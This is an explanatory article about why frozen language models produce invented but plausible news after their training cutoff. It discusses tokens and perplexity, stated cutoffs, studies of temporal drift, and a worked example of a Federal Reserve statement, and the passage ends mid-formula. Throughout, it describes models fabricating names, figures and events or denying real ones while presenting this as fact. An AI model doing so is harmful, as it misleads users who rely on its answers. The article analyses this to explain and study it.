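# Why language models invent plausible recent news after their training cutoff

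## What a training cutoff is and what a frozen model keeps

Large language models, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. They learn to do this from a very large body of text that ends at some date, called the training cutoff. Developers usually leave a model unchanged after releasing it. A model in this state is called frozen, because it learns nothing lasting after training. It can still write a convincing news report about the month after its cutoff, because it was trained on many earlier reports that follow recognisable patterns. The report may include an invented winner, vote count and date. This happens when the model lacks the facts but answers anyway, a habit that training can encourage by rewarding guesses.

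### Tokens, prediction and perplexity

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word may be a single token, while a rare surname may take several. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for one of the company's models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words, or a little under two tokens per word.

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. After the words "The minister resigned on", much of the probability falls on the seven days of the week, some on "health" (as in "health grounds") and almost none on "purple". In a step called sampling, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers. Developers can weight sampling towards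 the most likely tokens, but it always produces a token. A model with no information about the resignation still spreads its probability over the days of the week, and sampling still picks a day. An admission of ignorance is produced the same way, so it can appear only if the model gives its tokens enough probability.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as each came up, it is

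perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens "resigned", "on" and "Tuesday" the probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction.

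Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show which tokens were uncertain. Three tokens at 1/4 each would also give a perplexity of 4, although in the first text most of the uncertainty was about the day. Perplexity measures how expected a text is, not whether it is true, so if the model gives "Friday" the same 1/16 as "Tuesday", the two versions of the sentence have the same perplexity, whichever day the minister really went.

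### Pretraining, post-training and the freeze

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books, news and code, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to give the actual next token a higher probability. The same adjustments teach the model grammar, the usual structure of a court ruling and the capital of Peru, so facts are not stored separately from phrasing.

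Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less text. The developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and on judgments about which of two responses is better. This stage turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, and it largely determines how the model answers, including when it declines to. Post-training can also add facts, though that is not its main purpose.

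Major updates to a released model are rare, though a developer could in principle keep training it on each day's news. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *LLMLagBench*, a test that locates the end of a model's knowledge by asking about dated news events. Further training of a large model is often impractical, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes the weights that older knowledge depends on and the model gets worse at things it could do before. So developers usually put their improvements into a new model instead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the vast majority of providers keep the weights of a given version unchanged after its release. This is trivially true of models with downloadable weights, since the developer can't change the copies people already have.

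A frozen model keeps everything its weights held when training ended, without fading, for as long as it is used. Its knowledge of how news reports are written goes out of date slowly because reporting conventions change slowly, but its facts about who holds an office or what a regulation permits can be out of date within a week.

### What a stated cutoff means

Most developers publish a cutoff date for each model. According to Paleka and colleagues, the date is meant to tell users when answers become unreliable, and researchers who test a model by having it "forecast" past events should not treat it as a guarantee that the model holds nothing later. The date may describe only the pretraining text, in which case preference judgments collected afterwards can add a little newer information. Some developers, including the French company Mistral, gave no date at the time of their paper.

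A model also tends to know less about the last months before its cutoff. People keep writing about an event for months and years, so training data that ends in June contains much less about May than data collected a year later would. Probably for this reason, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes two dates. The training data cutoff is when the text ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is defined as the date through which a model's knowledge "is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's support article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 as the end of the training data. The model has some text for the five months in between, but users have little reason to rely on its knowledge of that period.

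The cutoff can also vary by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (the summary of a model's properties that a developer publishes with it), gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. A single date can only summarise this variation, and the effective cutoff, the point after which a model measurably stops recalling facts, may differ considerably from the stated one.

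Even taken at face value, stated cutoffs leave every model behind the news on the day it comes out:

- Claude Fable 5.2 has a cutoff of June 2026 in Anthropic's *Models overview*. The company released it on 9 November 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the model was already more than four months behind.
- For GPT-6 Astra, the date in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 30 April 2026. OpenAI introduced the model on 3 September, by the account of an independent catalogue, LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026), and offered it first to a limited set of organisations. The lag is four months.
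- Gemini 3.8 Flash, with its cutoff of March 2026, became generally available on 2 September, according to the release notes that Google keeps for developers. That makes five months, and well over a year and a half for the domains that stop at January 2025.

The lag between a model's training cutoff and its release currently seems to be usually about four or five months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has a cutoff of January 2026 and was released on 9 June. The lag can be shorter, as with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff in June. Claude Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later with the same cutoff, so a newer model does not always have more recent knowledge.

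The lag is also smallest at release and grows from then on. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027. On that date the model's knowledge will be about fourteen months out of date, and people may well still be asking it about the week's news.

### How later facts reach a frozen model

A frozen model can correctly answer a question about something that happened yesterday if the fact is in the text it is given. It predicts each token from the tokens before it, and those can come from any source. If a user pastes in this morning's article and asks who resigned, the model can copy the name from the article. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, is now large. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, or several long novels. But this text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model won't have the fact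 in a new conversation that doesn't include the article.

Besides the user, two common sources supply such text. One is the developer, who can put a passage called a system prompt before the user's first message. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude application stated that Donald Trump was the current president, inaugurated on 20 January 2025. The model's cutoff was November 2024. Developers also often supply today's date, which a frozen model cannot get from its weights.

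The other source is a search tool. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs the search and places the results in the context window, and the model uses them as it continues predicting. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Pęzik and colleagues describe it as the usual way of dealing with invented answers about recent events, but they note that the search may return an incomplete picture, or the model may fail to recognise that the question depends on the date and so use the tool poorly. Some models also run without search. In Anthropic's system for developers, for instance, an organisation's administrator can disable it. The model then relies on its weights, and Anthropic warns that if a user asks about events after the cutoff, "the model may not have accurate information."

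### Five answers to one question

An invented example helps distinguish the ways a model may respond when asked about events after its cutoff. Suppose Ana Ruiz won the 2022 mayoral election in a town called Port Ellery, then lost on 18 October 2026 to Tomas Lind, who took 52 per cent of the vote. In November, a user asks a model with a June 2026 cutoff who won the town's latest mayoral election.

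The model may reply that its information ends in June 2026 and that it cannot say. Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, is called abstention. An abstention can still include useful information. For example, a reply can state that Ruiz won in 2022 and warn that there may have been an election since, without claiming anything beyond what the weights contain.

Without the warning, "Ana Ruiz" is a stale answer, one that was true before the cutoff and that the model gives as if it were still true. Pęzik and colleagues found a similar case when they asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. The model relied on older, less protective American limits and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its legal threshold in February 2024,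 a few months after the model's likely cutoff. The example is imperfect, since a European rule does not make an American one false, but the answer gave the outdated impression that no stricter limit existed, and a reader would have had no way to notice.

A fabrication is specific content that a model presents as fact when it has no information about it. If the model replies that Petra Holm won with 54 per cent after promising to reopen the harbour railway, it has produced a fabrication. If it had answered "Tomas Lind, 52 per cent" by luck, the answer would have been true but still a fabrication, because the model had no information about the result. "Ruiz was popular in the spring and probably won" is a forecast, since the reader can see that it is a guess.

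With no record of the latest mayoral election in Port Ellery, the model may also reply that the town has held none since 2022. This is a denial, a statement that a real event did not happen. A denial can be worded much like an abstention, but "there was no election" is a false claim about the world, while "I have no record of an election" is a true statement about the model's information. Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was "no public record of a specific meeting" and added that details would need checking against reliable news sources. The two had met on 15 November, during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. When the researchers added a system prompt that put the model's cutoff in November 2023, the same model gave the correct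 date. Paleka and colleagues could not tell whether it had some later text in its weights or had guessed from October news about a possible visit.

Finally, if the user pastes in a report from the local paper, or a search tool finds one, the model can answer "Tomas Lind, with 52 per cent", and this time the answer has a source. If the report is mistaken, a model that repeats it faithfully will also be wrong, but it will not have invented the error.

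Inventing news is not an error in itself. It becomes fabrication when the model presents the invention as an account of what happened. A novelist may want a front page from 2031, and a journalism teacher may want a made-up council scandal for students to report on. If the user asked for fiction and the model presents the text as fiction, it has done the job properly, even if every name and number is imaginary.

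## Knowing how news is written versus knowing what happened

Genre knowledge is knowledge of how writers build a kind of text, including its order, stock phrases, tone and typical content, while fact knowledge is knowledge of what happened in a particular case. Suppose Tomas Lind won the Port Ellery election with 52 per cent of the vote. In a report of this result, the name and the number are slots, which are places in a text that only a particular fact, such as a name, number, date or outcome, can fill correctly. From genre knowledge alone, a model can predict that the report will name a winner and that the winning share is more likely to be 52 per cent than 97. It needs fact knowledge to pick out Lind and to prefer 52 to 54. A report that Petra Holm won with 54 per cent would be false, but it would still have the parts that readers expect of a local election story.

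A model can apply what it learned about how news is written to new events. The phrase "per cent of the vote" appears in reports of thousands of elections, so a model that learned it from old elections can use it for the next one. The name of an important election's winner may also appear thousands of times, but all of those mentions concern one event. They don't help the model name the next winner, and they can cause an error if it repeats the old winner's name.

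### Dividing a text's surprise

A little arithmetic makes the distinction more exact. The surprise of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the bit. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with 1/16 has 4 bits, and a certainty has none. Surprises add up, so for a whole text

total surprise = surprise of the wording tokens + surprise of the slot tokens

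Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token, measured in bits. In the earlier example, "resigned on Tuesday", the three tokens have surprises of 1, 1 and 4 bits, so the wording accounts for two of the six bits and the day for the other four. A model that had the fact would give "Tuesday" a probability close to 1. Its total surprise would fall to about 2 bits and its perplexity from 4 to about 1.6, even though its command of English would be no better.

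Even when a model predicts the day in a news story about a resignation, most of the improvement over an untrained model comes from knowing English and how such stories are written. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/65,536, so its surprise at any token is about 16 bits. That knowledge reduces the surprise at "Tuesday" to 4 bits. Knowing when the resignation happened would remove only those last 4 bits, but the model needs that fact to get the date right reliably.

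### How one training objective produces both

Pretraining does not mark which tokens are wording and which are slots for specific facts, but models learn the patterns that recur everywhere first. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *How do language models learn facts?* by training a small model on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the researchers inserted into sentence templates. The name always came before the attribute, so they could measure how well the model predicted the attribute tokens alone. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting memorized sentences.

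They compared the model with a "no knowledge baseline", the best result possible for a model that knows how common each attribute is but nothing about any individual. If one person in five works for a company called Global Dynamics, such a model gives that name a probability of 1/5 for everybody. The model in training reached this baseline quickly, so it could already have written a biography with a believable birthplace and employer. Its predictions of the attributes then stopped improving for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It started to attach the right attributes to the right names only after this plateau, although the training objective was the same throughout.

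Genre knowledge about a slot is the baseline, meaning how likely each filler is across all cases of that kind. Fact knowledge is whatever lowers the surprise below that baseline. For an event after its cutoff, a frozen model has only the baseline, and its predictions may depart from it. The model studied by Zucchet and colleagues became overconfident about people who were not in its training data as soon as it had learned about individuals who were.

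Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, worked out how fast each part of the surprise should shrink. They assumed that every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of wording it. The ways of wording are limited in number, but new facts keep appearing, a few of them very often and most of them rarely. Over N training sentences, the avoidable surprise per sentence is then at most about

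K / N^(1−α) + W / N

where W stands for the complexity of the wording and K for that of the knowledge. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when rare facts make up more of the total. If α is 1/2, a hundred times as much text divides the wording term by 100 but the knowledge term only by 10. There is also a remainder that no training can remove, such as the free choice between two phrasings of the same fact.

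The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and gives only an upper limit. More seriously, Pan and colleagues assumed the separation, so their result shows what would follow from it and is not evidence that real text divides so neatly. Their experiments, again with synthetic people, do support the predicted order, since models learned frequent facts before rare ones. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) starts from a similar split between regularities and random facts, then proves a theorem about the facts that a model has no room to store.

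### What goes out of date first

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran the classic test of this distinction on real news in *Mind the Gap*. The experiment is now dated, since their main model had only 287 million weights, which is small by current standards. They trained it on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity also depends on the articles, which are longer in some months, so they trained a control model for comparison. It had the same design and the same amount of training text, but that text extended into the two test years, excluding the test articles.

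The outdated model's perplexity was 6 per cent higher than the control's on WMT, a public collection (22.45 against 21.11), and 16 per cent higher on CustomNews, a larger collection that the researchers assembled (21.33 against 18.38). Much of the difference between 6 and 16 per cent probably comes from the controls, because about 35 per cent of the CustomNews control's training text was from the test years, compared with 6 per cent for the WMT control. On both collections, the gap between the outdated model and the control widened as the months passed. A model 60 per cent larger had lower perplexity overall but fell behind at the same rate.

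These increases seem modest for a model that had missed up to two years of news, as one would expect if most of an article is standard wording. Perplexity rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers, which usually fill the slots in that wording. The model did badly on names that had become prominent in politics, such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi. Perplexity also rose faster for articles on politics and sport than for articles on lifestyle.

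Lazaridou and colleagues then looked at 287 words that were new in the test period or had become much more common, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern". The perplexity for these words was about 695 at the first mention in an article and 76 at the second, if the first was still in the text the model could take in. The model could copy the name and could already predict where in an article a name is likely to recur, but it still had not learned who Jacinda Ardern was. When the model could no longer take in the first mention, the perplexity at the second was 2,719. This is even worse than at the first mention, perhaps because writers introduce an unfamiliar name with a job title or an explanation and later use it alone.

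This kind of copying lets a pasted article or search result make up for a missing fact. Two further tests by Lazaridou and colleagues support this. When they asked models who held various government posts in 2019, models whose training text ended earlier generally did worse. But when they asked about news stories from 2009 and supplied the stories, a model trained to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained to the end of 2009.

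In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small model for each year from 2011 to 2022. All twelve had nearly the same average score on general tests, but how well they predicted the names of new national leaders, and "COVID-19", depended on when their training text ended. The similar scores are only weak evidence that skill is separate from factual knowledge, because the models did about as well as guessing on three of the five tests, and models that cannot do a test will score alike whatever their dates.

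### Facts that outlast the cutoff

Not every fact in a model's weights goes out of date. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) give the example of Alaska. Its capital is unlikely to change in twenty years, but it is nearly impossible to predict who will be governor by then. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018, in one case with the year attached to each example, and then had them complete statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for …" for 2019 and 2020.

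None of the models could predict the facts that had changed after training. The model trained with dates scored slightly higher than the same model trained without them (22.2 against 19.8 out of 100), and Dhingra and colleagues think this is because it carried unchanged facts forward. The model without dates could give an outdated answer even when the change fell within its training period. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, it gave Janet Yellen, who had been in the news for more of the training period than Jerome Powell, who replaced her in February 2018.

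A model is usually right to carry facts forward from its training data, since most people who held an office last month still hold it this month. A correct name in a report on post-cutoff events is therefore poor evidence that the model has any information about those events. A fabricated report of a Federal Reserve meeting may well name the right chair, so confirming the name gives a reader little reason to trust the rest of the report.

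### A model with nothing after 1930

After a gap of a year or two, the world still has a lot in common with the one a model learned about. A longer gap should better separate knowing how news is written from knowing what happened. However, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to behave as if its cutoff were decades earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge. A model trained only on old text is therefore a better test.

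Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a model they released in April. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model, using the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". This measure, called surprisal, was in bits per byte, or roughly per character. It rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

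Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the test independently with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. Talkie's surprise averaged 1.138 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.605 for events after it, an increase of 41 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the same decades, so later events are not simply harder to predict. Llama's surprise was 42 per cent higher on the 38 events after its own cutoff in 2023, an increase much like talkie's, though the sample is small.

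A description of an event mixes wording with facts, and both would raise the surprise score that a model with a 1930 cutoff gives to an entry about a satellite. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested recall. They described an event and asked for its year and a correct detail that the description had not given. The version of talkie tuned for conversation gave both for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. When the year was not required, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. This boundary is much sharper than the one in the surprise scores, probably because the recall questions depend almost entirely on facts rather than wording.

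Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but on text from the modern web. The two performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie was well behind on tests of knowledge, though removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that the rest comes from errors in machine transcription of old pages and from the different range of subjects in old books. A model trained on text that stops in 1930 seems to gain a general command of English about as well as one trained on the web, while missing most of a century of facts.

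Some text from after the cutoff got into talkie's training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws. It also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from books catalogued under the wrong date, or from old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced leaks in their own model, which has a cutoff of 1913, to long-running serials filed under the year of their first issue. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the training text through the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

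The answer about Roosevelt also mixes fact and error. It names two real laws, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, but dates both to 1935, when Congress had passed them in 1933. Enough had leaked for talkie to name the laws but apparently not enough to date them, and it filled in the dates anyway. Transcription software can make a similar mistake. Levine and colleagues found that recognition systems based on current AI models read old pages more accurately than conventional ones but tended to insert modern facts into the text.

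### News about events that never happened

Invented news is also useful in research. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer from the documents they are given. Real news works poorly for this because each new generation of models may have learned the answers in training. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten events each, then write 1,800 news articles about them.

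The procedure separated inventing the facts from writing the articles. For each event, GPT-4o first produced an outline of 20 to 30 single-sentence facts about invented people and organisations. In one timeline, a blogger called Selvia Renek investigates where a firm named Amber Glaze Delights gets its supplies. GPT-4o proposed several incompatible next steps and the program picked one at random, to keep the plot from following real events under changed names. GPT-4o then chose facts from the outline and wrote them up in a progressive, conservative, objective or sensational style. An automatic check found that the articles contained the chosen facts in 98 per cent of cases. NEOQA shows that a model can write up supplied facts as news in several styles, but the researchers did not test whether people find the articles natural.

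In a control experiment, Glockner and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could guess the answers without seeing the articles. They gave it a sample of the questions, each with four possible answers. When asked how many days had passed between two events, it chose correctly 24.4 per cent of the time, about what blind guessing would give. On questions that linked two facts about the plot, it reached 53.6 per cent. Nothing it had learned could have covered these events, so it must have been picking the likelier answer. For instance, one question asks what Renek doubted about a certification programme, and the answer is whether it would be robust enough, a common doubt for a critic to have. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspect that GPT-4 Turbo had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the material. If so, plots by human authors might be harder to guess.

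### Where the division blurs

"Markets fell after the announcement" is a stock phrase of financial news. It is also a claim that there was an announcement and that prices fell after it, with a hint that one caused the other. Replacing "fell" with "rose" gives an equally idiomatic sentence that may have the opposite truth value, so "fell" is a slot, even though it is a common verb and not a name or number. Even "resigned", which was counted as wording in the arithmetic above, is a claim, since the minister might have been dismissed.

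Such slots are awkward because they carry little information. If a model's knowledge of the genre already gives "fell" a probability of 1/2, the fact carries only 1 bit, and a model without it will guess right about half the time, though even a correct guess is a fabrication. A name can carry ten bits or more, so a guess at it will nearly always be wrong.

The distinction is therefore safer to apply to information than to words. We can compare any token's probability with and without the facts of the event. Supplying the facts might raise "Tuesday" from 1/16 to nearly 1, a gain of about 4 bits, and "fell" from 1/2 to nearly 1, a gain of about 1 bit, while "the" hardly changes. By this measure, tokens range gradually from pure convention to pure fact. The mix varies between texts, and a central bank's interest rate statement has an unusually large share of fixed wording around the few words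 and numbers that report the decision.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that perplexity after the training cutoff rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers, but common nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. If words divided cleanly into those that carry facts and those that carry style, perplexity would have risen only for names, numbers and dates. Some of the rise for common nouns must come from new events, as when a drought leads newspapers to mention reservoirs more often, and some may come from changes in how people write. The study's figures do not separate the two.

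*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, associate particular sentence patterns with particular subjects and rely on that association at the expense of meaning. A sentence pattern therefore gives such a model a hint about what to fill in, whether or not the hint fits the case.

Finally, a model's knowledge of genre is specific to the period of its training text. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short everyday scene in the prose of around 1800, with biscuits at the hearth in place of cookies. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, dropped from 66 to 54 per cent, while two models trained only on text from before the First World War each gained about four points. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filling gaps in texts from 1831 to 1930, counting the candidate passage to which a model assigned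 the highest probability as its answer. Talkie chose correctly 39.5 per cent of the time and its modern twin 18.2 per cent. Models trained on recent text could do worse than chance because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in modern prose than to the real passages.

Modern models do better when they can write freely. When GPT-6 Astra is told to write something from 1884, a dating program usually places the prose within four years of that date. But the prose still reads as pastiche. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate whatever is most foreign to modern readers. For example, they use "thee" and "thou" where no Victorian novelist would have, and they make women implausibly pious.

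## A central bank statement written without knowing the decision

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which has twelve voting members, sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The committee publishes a short statement after each meeting. These statements make a good example because much of their wording repeats from one meeting to the next, and anyone can look up the correct details for the parts that change.

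On 28 October 2026 the committee kept the range at 3¾ to 4 per cent. A model whose training ended before that day had no information about the decision, but its training data included many earlier statements.

### How much of the wording carries over

The October statement, reprinted in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), has 171 words, counting "3-3/4" and the vote, "10 - 2", as one word each. The previous statement, from 16 September, had 129 words, of which 116 (90 per cent) reappear in October in the same order. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) quoted most of the September text, and 杨 (2026), in *美联储10月声明全文对比*, marked every difference between the two statements for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

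Those 116 words make up only 68 per cent of the longer October text. Of the other 55 words, 33 are in a sentence about the two members who voted against the decision. September's statement had no such sentence because all twelve members had agreed. But the Federal Reserve (2026) statement of 29 July, when three members dissented, has the same sentence with different names. If the 26 words that match are also counted as carried over, only 29 of October's 171 words are new.

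Of the 29 words, seven are the dissenters' names and the "and" between them, and eighteen are in a rewritten sentence about inflation. The other four are the vote, "strong" in place of September's "solid", and "maintain" and "at" in place of the wording for a rate rise.

The committee's June and July 2026 statements were even more alike. In July, the committee kept 127 of June's 129 words. It changed the vote, replaced "reaffirmed" with "is continuing" in a sentence about bank reserves, and added the sentence about dissenters.

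Economists have measured this kind of repetition over longer periods, usually with cosine similarity. This method turns each text into a list of word counts and compares the two lists:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … ) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … ))

Here a₁ is the number of times the first word in the vocabulary occurs in one text, and b₁ is its count in the other. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. "The committee decided to raise rates" and "the committee decided to cut rates" share five of their six words, so they score 5/6, or 0.83, although they report opposite decisions.

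Acosta and Meade (2015), in *Hanging on Every Word*, applied this kind of measure to the Fed's statements and found that successive statements had become more alike over time. Ehrmann and Talmi, in *Starting from a Blank Page?*, studied the Bank of Canada's announcements and found that markets were generally calmer when a statement resembled the previous one, but that prices moved more when a substantial change followed a run of similar statements. Investors evidently read these statements for the changes, which a frozen model cannot copy from an earlier text.

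### The slots in the October statement

The table compares two models, one with a training cutoff of 31 October 2025, almost exactly a year before the meeting, and one with a cutoff of 30 June 2026. For each slot, it shows the most recent entry that could be in each model's training text. The entries show what a model would write if it repeated the latest entry in its training text, and are not outputs from real models.

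| Slot | 28 October 2026 | Last entry before the 2025 cutoff | Last entry before the 2026 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3¾ to 4 per cent | 3¾ to 4 per cent | 3½ to 3¾ per cent |
| Direction | no change | down a quarter point | no change |
| Pace of the economy | strong | moderate | solid |
| Vote | 10–2 | 10–2 | 12–0 |
| Dissenters | Cook and Hammack, for a rise | Miran, for a larger cut; Schmid, for no change | none |
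| Chair | Kevin Warsh | Jerome Powell | Kevin Warsh |

The 2025 entries come from the Federal Reserve's statement of 29 October (Federal Reserve, 2025), and the June entries come from its statement of 17 June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Each model would get two of the six slots right. The older model would be right about the range and the vote, and the newer model about the direction and the chair.

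The older model got the range right by coincidence. The committee had cut the range to 3½ to 3¾ per cent by April 2026, then raised it in September, its first increase since July 2023. The increase reversed the cut, so year-old information gave the right range when more recent information didn't. A model with the 2025 cutoff would also have been wrong if it had continued the trend of falling rates instead of repeating the last range.

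The second model's error with the range has a different cause. It could correctly guess that the committee made no change in October and still write 3½ to 3¾ per cent, because it had missed the rise in September. Unlike the direction of a single decision, the range depends on every decision so far. One missed change therefore makes it wrong at every later meeting until another change happens to cancel it.

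A model could have filled in some details of these statements correctly from memory. Every statement from October 2025 to October 2026 gives the committee's inflation target as 2 per cent, and in each one the committee either left the range unchanged or moved it by a quarter point.

The names become outdated sooner. The Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026) records that Warsh took over as chair on 22 May 2026. A model with the 2025 cutoff could have learned that Powell's term as chair was due to end that month, but not who would succeed him. Powell remains on the committee as a governor, so a draft could correctly list him as a member, but calling him chair would be about five months out of date.

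Some of the other voters changed as well, since most regional Reserve Bank presidents take turns voting. According to the member list in the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, seven of the twelve people who voted in October 2025 were still voting members a year later. Neither of the two dissenters was among them, so a draft that repeated their names would have attributed votes to two people who could no longer vote.

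The model has to guess the remaining slots, and the dissenters are the hardest. There are 66 ways to choose two people from a committee of twelve, so a random guess would be right one time in 66. Recent votes would help a little. Beth Hammack had already dissented in April and July, and if a model assumed she would dissent again, it would have eleven candidates left for the second name. But Lisa Cook would have seemed an unlikely choice, because she had voted with the majority in April, June, July and September. The other two July dissenters, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, supported the decision in October.

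The pairing was also unusual. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a governor and a regional president had not dissented together for 34 years. This must mean on the same side, since Stephen Miran, a governor, and Jeffrey Schmid, a regional president, both dissented in October 2025, Miran because he wanted a larger cut and Schmid because he wanted none. Knowing what usually happens is little help in predicting an outcome this rare.

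### When the form itself goes out of date

A model with the 2025 cutoff would also have written the wrong kind of statement. The October 2025 statement has 366 words, more than twice as many as the October 2026 statement, and the two have no complete sentence in common. The 2025 statement names every member who voted for the decision, starting with the chair. The first statement under Warsh, in June 2026, had 129 words and gave only the vote total, 12–0.

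The old form had seemed very stable. A 77-word paragraph on how the committee would monitor incoming information was identical in October 2025 and in the last long statement, which the Federal Reserve (2026) issued on 29 April. It was missing from the June statement. Knowledge of a genre usually stays accurate much longer than knowledge of facts, but an institution can suddenly replace its standard form. 杨 describes the new style as minimalist and associates it with Warsh.

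The old form also includes the chair's name, which the real statement has omitted since June. "Jerome H. Powell, Chair" would therefore be wrong both because Powell is no longer chair and because the statement would not name him even if he were. A news report about the meeting would still need the chair's name.

Even standard wording in the old form of the statement could reflect a policy decision. In April, three of the twelve members, Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, agreed with keeping the rate unchanged but voted against the statement because they objected to an "easing bias", meaning wording that suggested the next move would be a cut. They probably had in mind a sentence about the "extent and timing of additional adjustments" to the range. A model would treat that sentence as a stock phrase, since a close variant had appeared in October 2025, when the committee was cutting rates.

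### How small uncertainties multiply

A model may have a good chance of filling each slot correctly and still have a poor chance of filling them all. Suppose that it writes a news report about a Fed meeting after its cutoff, and that the report has five slots. Its chances of getting them right, chosen purely for illustration, are 0.7 for the direction, 0.9 for the chair, 0.5 for the description of the economy, 0.6 for the vote and 0.8 for the range. If the slots are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all five are right is

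0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.151

The average draft would have 3.5 of the five slots right, but only about 15 per cent of such drafts would be right throughout. Checking one slot would not help much, because a slot picked at random from a draft with at least one error would still be correct about 65 per cent of the time.

The errors would also barely affect how well a draft matched the real text. In the October statement, twelve words give the direction, the range, the pace of the economy, the vote and the dissenters' names. If a model got all twelve wrong and the rest right, 93 per cent of its words would still match.

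Perplexity is just as insensitive. At the probabilities above, the surprise of the five correct entries adds up to about 2.7 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per token over a 300-token report. A model that was certain of all five facts would always produce a correct report, while one that had to guess them would do so about one time in seven. If the two were equally good at everything else, the first model's perplexity would be only about 0.6 per cent lower.

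### One wrong guess, consistently carried through

The five slots are not really independent. If a model knows the previous range and decides that the committee raised it by a quarter point, the new range follows by addition. In that case the range needs no separate guess, the factor of 0.8 drops out of the calculation, and the share of entirely correct drafts rises from 15 to 19 per cent. In general, the chance that everything is right is

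P(first slot right) × P(second right, given the first) × P(third right, given the first two) × …

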